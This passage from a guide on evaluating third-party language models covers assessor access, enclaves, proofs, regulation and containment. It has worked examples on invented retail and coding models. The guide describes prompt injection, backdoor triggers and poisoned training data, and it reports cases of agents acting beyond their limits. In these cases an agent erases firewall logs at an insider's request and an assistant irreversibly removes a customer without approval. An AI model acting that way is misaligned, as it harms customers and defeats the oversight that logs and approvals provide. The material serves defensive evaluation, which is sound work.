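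| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's abilities by a rival; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation results | Accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that continues after it should have ended |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They rate write access to the internals as the most dangerous kind overall, and queries and evaluation results as among the least dangerous. Queries still carry some risk because a rival can train its own model on the answers. But any paying customer can do that, so a provider that already sells access adds little risk by letting an assessor send the same queries.

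The table is also too coarse for some requests. It puts activations and weights in one row, but that row's high theft rating comes mainly from the risk that someone copies the weights. An assessor who needs only activations for a few hundred prompts can point this out and offer to let the provider choose the layers.

Sharing a model's weights can lead to accidental exposure. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues recommend that providers log evaluators' sessions, use credentials that expire automatically, and give access to weights only in environments where nobody can export them. Evaluators should agree to destroy the data afterwards and to report any breach.

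### Access without a copy of the weights

A structured interface lets the assessor test the model's weights without removing them from the provider's servers. The assessor might send a program that records activations or fine-tunes the model, and receive only the program's results. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the provider supplies a mock model and mock data, the assessor uses them to develop the tests, and the provider runs the finished tests on the real model.

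The provider has to choose carefully what such an interface returns, because harmless-looking results can reveal weights in combination. In the earlier toy model with a width of two, the hidden vectors for the first two prompts were (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the fourth token's logits were 3 and −1. Someone who sees both the hidden vectors and the logits can write the token's two secret weights as $a$ and $b$ and solve

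$$2a + b = 3, \qquad a + 3b = -1,$$

which gives $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, the true values. In a model with a width of 8,192, the same method would recover the whole last layer from 8,192 suitable prompts. The provider can prevent this by returning activations from a middle layer without the full logits, or by limiting the number of prompts.

An assessor using a structured interface cannot prove which model is behind it and has to trust the provider, though they can compare the interface's log-probabilities with those of the public service. Each test takes little more computation than it would on the assessor's own machines, but the provider's engineers have to build and secure the interface.

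On-site review gives the assessor much more to compare, because reviewers can read internal documents, question staff and look for contradictions between the documents and the answers. More sensitive industries provide precedents. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. On-site review mainly takes staff time, and the number of parameters in the model hardly affects how much. For METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a person-year for one question about one company.

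Reviewers still have to trust that the company showed them everything relevant, and the public has to trust the reviewers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Any assessor who accepts confidential evidence should negotiate the same right beforehand, so that readers can tell whether undisclosed evidence supports a conclusion.

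A secure enclave reduces how much the provider and the assessor have to trust each other. It is a protected environment inside a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't easily read it. The provider first commits to a hash of the weights. The enclave then loads the weights and the assessor's test program, hashes each, and signs both hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If this signature, called a hardware attestation, is valid and the hashes match, the assessor knows that a genuine chip ran the agreed program on the committed weights. The provider keeps its weights secret, and the assessor can keep the test prompts secret, which makes it much harder for the provider to give them special treatment.

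The assessor still has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from current server processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. The attack requires physical access, which a provider with its own data centre has. Attestation also covers only the copy of the model in the enclave. To show that customers get the same model, the provider would have to run the public service in enclaves too.

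Enclaves add little computing overhead. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of under 7% for most typical queries to language models, and almost none for the largest models tested, which had about 70 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics processor. The overhead could be higher for a model with more than a trillion parameters, because it needs many processors, all of which have to attest and encrypt the traffic between them.

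A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider commits to the weights, answers a query, and then computes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce that answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. But it shows only that the provider did the calculation correctly. The proof can also be produced for a model with a backdoor, and it doesn't cover answers the provider gives to anyone else.

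These proofs take a great deal of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. DeepSeek V4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters used, each proof would take nearly an hour, and proofs for 3,000 test answers would occupy one machine for about four months. Newer methods may well be faster.

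The assessor can save most of that time by choosing 50 of the 3,000 answers at random, after the provider has committed to the weights and given all its answers, and asking for proofs of those alone. At an hour each, that takes about two days. If the provider had used a different model for 5% of the answers, the chance of catching it would be

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

But if it had replaced only the three answers that showed a failure, the chance would be about 5%. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a cheaper substitute but would usually miss a provider that hides a few bad results.

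### Who can demand access

Regulators have the strongest powers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider is complying with the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can require access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Customers can't use Article 92, but a company that builds the model into its own AI system can complain to the Commission's AI Office that the provider has broken the Act.

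The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but providers that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the code does not define "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels AL1 to AL3 to fill this gap, but a provider can still argue for less access.

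The main commitments in the United States are voluntary too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also announced there that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

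These audits could help customers, but only if the auditor publishes findings about the risk that concerns them. A retailer worried about prompt injection learns little from an audit of whether a model could help build a weapon. The pledges don't give the retailer a right to commission its own audit.

Most organisations therefore have to get access through their contracts, and they have the most influence before they sign. The contract can name the exact model version, require notice of changes, and permit security testing from more than one account. It can also entitle the customer to the provider's full test reports and to brief access to an unfiltered version after any major update. For more sensitive material, the two sides can agree on an outside laboratory that the provider trusts with it. The contract should state which conclusions the laboratory may share, and allow it to report that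 missing evidence prevented it from reaching one.

A small customer may get none of this from a large provider. The assessor should still make the request in writing and record the answer, because a provider that won't show its training records to one buyer may show them to a laboratory that acts for fifty buyers. A refusal is weak evidence about the model, since a provider with nothing to hide may still want to protect its trade secrets or save its engineers' time. Whatever the reason for the refusal, the assessor should keep the unknown on the list of threats.

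## Restricting use and writing the verdict

When testing ends and the provider has refused further access, some threats will remain on the list. The organisation must then set up its own systems to withstand them. NIST (2025) recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application around it to reduce the harm from outputs that an attacker controls.

Official guidance is largely consistent on the measures. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a finished European standard, lets an organisation use a poorly documented model but requires it to justify the choice in writing (for example, because there is no alternative supplier), assess the risk, add controls and share the documentation with users. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers models that use tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it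 with CISA and the NSA in the United States, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and agencies from Canada and New Zealand.

NIST's guidance is at an earlier stage. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft, and the *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on it. In October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for language models or agents. Neither ETSI nor ASD gives failure rates for the measures, so each organisation has to test the measures it uses.

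### Containing the threats that remain

| Measure | Unknown it covers | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the data the model sees | What the provider stores; whether a hostile message can extract records | Misuse of the data the model still needs |
| Limit the model's actions | Attacks computed from the weights; hidden triggers | Small harms within the limits, repeated many times |
| Check outputs with ordinary software | Any hidden flaw that leads to a forbidden output | Outputs that obey the rules but are wrong |
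| Require human approval | Whether the model will misuse a costly action | Tired or misled approvers |
| Log the model's use | Silent changes; attacks nobody predicted | Harm already done; an attacker who succeeds at the first attempt |
| Keep a replacement ready | A bad update, a withdrawn model or a flaw discovered later | Flaws that the replacement shares |

The limits on data and actions matter most, because they hold even if every other judgement about the model is wrong. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC blog post, that a language model can't enforce such limits itself because it has no built-in way to tell instructions from data in the text it receives. For the same reason, he thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

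He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While Model A is talking to a customer, it should be able to do only what that customer could do on the retailer's website. The retailer's software should identify the customer from the login session, never from anything the model writes, and should check permission at every request. In one of ASD's scenarios, a support agent keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up, and an attacker who has compromised a scheduling tool uses those permissions to get into account management and then refunds.

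The rule is harder to apply to Model B, which reads open-source libraries that anyone could have written. Applied strictly, it would leave the model with no privileges. A workable compromise is to let Model B write to a separate copy of the code, which nothing else uses until a programmer approves it, and to give it no passwords or network connection. Switching off unused features also reduces the testing needed. For example, if a service needs only text and image input is switched off, the assessor doesn't have to test attacks hidden in pictures.

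Ordinary software can then check what the model produces. For each refund, Model A fills in an order number and an amount, and a program confirms that the order belongs to the customer, that nobody has refunded it already, and that the money goes back to the original card. The program can't check whether the item arrived damaged. A second AI model might judge that better, and ASD suggests using one to validate tasks. But nobody outside the provider knows Model A's base model, so the second model might share it, and the same message could fool both. The second model should therefore supplement the program, not replace it. Filters that block known hostile phrases are weaker still, because attackers can keep rewording their messages.

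Human approval suits actions that are expensive or hard to undo. ASD wants the system's designers or operators, not the model, to decide which actions need approval. A small action can also be irreversible. ASD (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal.

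The approver should see the order itself and not the model's summary, because an attacker who controls the model also writes the summary. The software should also limit how many requests an account can make. If approvers catch nine in ten bad requests, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

Logs should include failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it. The model must not be able to edit the logs. In another of ASD's scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. Recording whose text the model was processing also helps, because otherwise the log will show only that a trusted agent issued a refund, which looks normal.

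The replacement can be another model or a process that doesn't use one. In 2023 guidelines quoted by SC Media, CISA and the NCSC ask organisations to be ready to switch to alternatives for mission-critical systems. The retailer could go back to a web form and its own staff, and the software company could keep an earlier coding model installed. Both should rehearse the switch, because an untested fallback may not work.

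Altering the model is a less reliable way to contain a threat. ASD's (2025) guidance on AI supply chains suggests that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a downloaded model can reduce some poisoning. But NIST cites research in which backdoors survived a customer's fine-tuning, so the software company can't rule out a backdoor just because it has fine-tuned Model B on its own code. It can deal with malware in the model's files much more reliably by accepting only file formats that can't contain executable code.

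### The form of a verdict

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. An ordinary customer's verdict can follow the same principle. It needs eight parts:

- the claim, limited to a particular use
- the exact version of the model
- the access the assessor had
- the tests, and how strong they were
- the assumptions
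- the residual unknowns
- the conditions of use
- an expiry date

The strength of a test means what it would probably have found if the problem existed, and reports often omit it. Consider the sentence "No backdoors were found." An assessor who never looked for one could write it truthfully. Here is a better version for Model B:

> Between 9 and 20 November 2026, we ran a trigger scanner on the weights of Model B, whose hash is in the record. The scanner had found 8 of the 10 backdoors we planted in copies by fine-tuning. We also compared the security of the model's code under 40 conditions. We found no backdoor, but we could have missed a rare trigger or one that entered during the main phase of training.

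A reader can argue with this version, for instance by objecting that ten planted backdoors are too few. Detecting 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A reader who finds that too weak can ask for more copies or a different kind of backdoor.

The claim should be about the system in use, such as "this shop can use Model A for refunds up to £40 without risking more than a stated loss". Some uses won't support any such claim. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

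### Events that reopen the evaluation

An expiry date is necessary even for a model that never changes, because attackers' methods improve. Some events should reopen the evaluation before then.

- **The model's outputs shift.** An alarm from log-probability tracking is reason enough to retest.
- **The provider releases a new version.** ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. ASD advises customers to keep a register of approved versions and to test each new one before adding it.
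- **The organisation adds a tool or a data source.** The organisation should analyse the new use and review its existing controls, as the Federal Reserve advises banks to do.
- **Someone publishes a relevant attack.** The assessor tries it on the model and on any known relative. If the attack involves poisoned web pages, the provider may be able to say whether it collected them, provided that it recorded the address and date of each page as ETSI recommends.
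- **The provider discloses something.** It might name the base model, report a theft of the weights or correct an earlier statement. If a statement turns out to be false, the assessor should look again at every other line that depends on the provider's word.

An event does not always require the assessor to repeat the whole assessment. If Model A gains a new data source, the training data test results still hold, but the assessor has to repeat the prompt injection tests because strangers may be able to write in that source. If the event is serious, the organisation should remove the model's tools before investigating.

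### The verdicts on Model A and Model B

The retailer originally wanted Model A to search all customer records and issue refunds of any size. The software company hoped that Model B could put its changes straight into the next release. The table gives the results of the invented tests and the verdicts based on them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Acceptable for questions about a customer's own orders and for refunds up to £40 | Acceptable for drafting code that programmers review |
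| Version | The dated name that the interface returned in November 2026 | The files whose hash is in the record |
| Access | Text and the five highest log-probabilities | Weights |
| Ordinary use | 30,000 past requests, no leaks of another customer's record; upper bound 0.011% | Vulnerable code in 20% of answers to difficult security tasks |
| Hostile inputs | 27 improper refunds in 300 automated searches of up to 200 messages each | The model obeyed 62 of 200 hostile comments hidden in code |
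| Hidden behaviour | 20 customer details varied, such as language and date; no repeatable difference | Trigger scan and 40 conditions; no backdoor found |
| Assumptions | The version name is accurate; the provider treats all accounts alike; the login and refund software works | The planted backdoors resemble real ones; reviewers read every change |
| Residual unknowns | Base model, rare triggers, attacks computed from the weights, what the provider stores | Training data, rare triggers, subjects nobody thought to test |
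| Conditions of use | Own orders only; no addresses or card details; 200 refunds a day; account locked after five rejected requests | No network or passwords; separate copy of the code; automatic scan and human review; second reviewer for login, payment and build files |
| Decision | Accept with limits; refuse the original plan | Accept with limits; refuse unreviewed releases |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027 | 31 May 2027 |

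For the leak test, the assessor used invented customers and switched off the software that restricts Model A to one customer's record. Otherwise the result would have shown only that the software worked. A program graded the answers. It had caught 180 of 200 leaks that the assessor planted, or 90%, so by the usual rule for clean results the bound is

$$\frac{3}{0.9 \times 30{,}000} \approx 0.011\%.$$

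The shop has 5,000 chats a day, so the test can't rule out about four leaks a week from ordinary requests alone. The retailer considers that too many, and attacks could cause far more, so it refuses to let the model search all records, even though the assessor never saw a leak. With the restriction on, the model can't access other customers' records and so can't reveal them.

The refund tests ran with the restrictions on. A search succeeded when the attacker got a refund that the retailer's policy forbids but its software can't detect as a violation, such as one for an item that wasn't damaged. This happened in 9% of searches, so someone who ran 25 independent searches would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. In 24 of the 27 successes, the refund software had already rejected at least five requests. Locking the account after the fifth rejection would have prevented those 24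 and left three successes, or 1% of searches.

The cap on refunds limits the loss to £8,000 a day, but it resets at midnight and staff don't check the totals until nine each morning. An attacker could therefore take £8,000 after one morning's check and another £8,000 after midnight, for a total of £16,000 before staff looked again. The retailer decides it could bear that loss once. When the allowance ran out, honest customers would also have to wait for a member of staff, which is annoying but tolerable.

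ASD advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and even the restricted version of Model A may not qualify. The cap makes the refunds fairly low-risk. The order histories are harder to judge because the provider may be storing them. That risk is probably acceptable for a furniture shop, but a pharmacy's orders reveal customers' illnesses, so a pharmacy should limit the model to general questions about delivery and returns.

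For Model B, the assessor wrote 40 versions of the coding tasks, each with one added detail such as a country or an industry, and collected 450 answers to each version and to the original tasks without an added detail. With that many answers, the assessor had about an 80% chance of detecting any single detail that raised the rate of vulnerable code from 20% to 28%. Three details seemed to make a difference, but about two would be expected to do so by chance alone. None of the three made a difference when the assessor retested them with new tasks and 1,000 answers each.

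The other two results for Model B are more worrying. It wrote vulnerable code in a fifth of its answers without any trigger, and followed 31% of the hostile comments. If the automatic scan caught half of the vulnerable changes, the reviewers caught four fifths of the rest, and all real changes were as difficult as the test tasks, 2% of changes would still carry a flaw into a release, or ten of the 500 made each month. The company's programmers, working without the model on the same tasks and with the same checks, let through 3%. That makes Model B acceptable as a drafting tool. The 2% does not apply to a backdoor, though, because whoever planted one would choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss.

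### How one answer would change each decision

Suppose Model A's provider discloses that its base model is a named open-weight model, which it has lightly fine-tuned. The assessor downloads the base model, practises on it, and finds a message that gets an improper refund from Model A on 52 of 100 fresh accounts at the first attempt. The maximum loss is still £16,000, but the retailer had accepted that loss because it was unlikely. Now anyone who downloads the same model might cause it, and locking accounts after five rejected requests won't help because there are no rejected requests. The retailer would keep Model A for questions about orders but send every refund to staff for approval.

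A reassuring answer would change much less. If the provider showed that it had trained Model A from scratch and protected the weights well, the retailer would have less reason to fear an attacker with a copy of the model. It still couldn't relax the limits on refunds, because the assessor's attacks had worked without a copy.

Suppose Model B's provider lets an outside laboratory search the training data. The laboratory finds 300 documents that pair an odd phrase with insecure code, and when the assessor adds the phrase to the coding tasks, the share of vulnerable answers rises from 20% to 85%. The company should then refuse this version altogether, switch to its replacement, and use the logs to find and recheck every change Model B wrote.

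If the search is complete and finds nothing suspicious, the company could drop the second reviewer for login, payment and build files. It should keep the first reviewer, because clean data doesn't change the model's ordinary error rate or make it less vulnerable to hostile comments.

### Judging someone else's report

ETSI requires organisations to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so a report from the provider or an outside laboratory can't be the whole of an evaluation. It can save a lot of work if the answers to these questions are good:

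- Which exact version did the assessors test, and is it the one on offer?
- Did they test the bare model, the whole service or both?
- What could they see and change, and who chose the tests?
- For each clean result, how many independent inputs did they try, and what would the test have caught?
- Did the attacks adapt to the model, and which model or people wrote them?
- Which conclusions depend on the provider's word or on evidence that readers can't see?
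- What did the assessors leave untested, and which measure contains each of those threats?
- Do the conditions of use match the tools and data that the buyer plans to connect?
- When does the verdict expire, and has anything happened since to reopen it?
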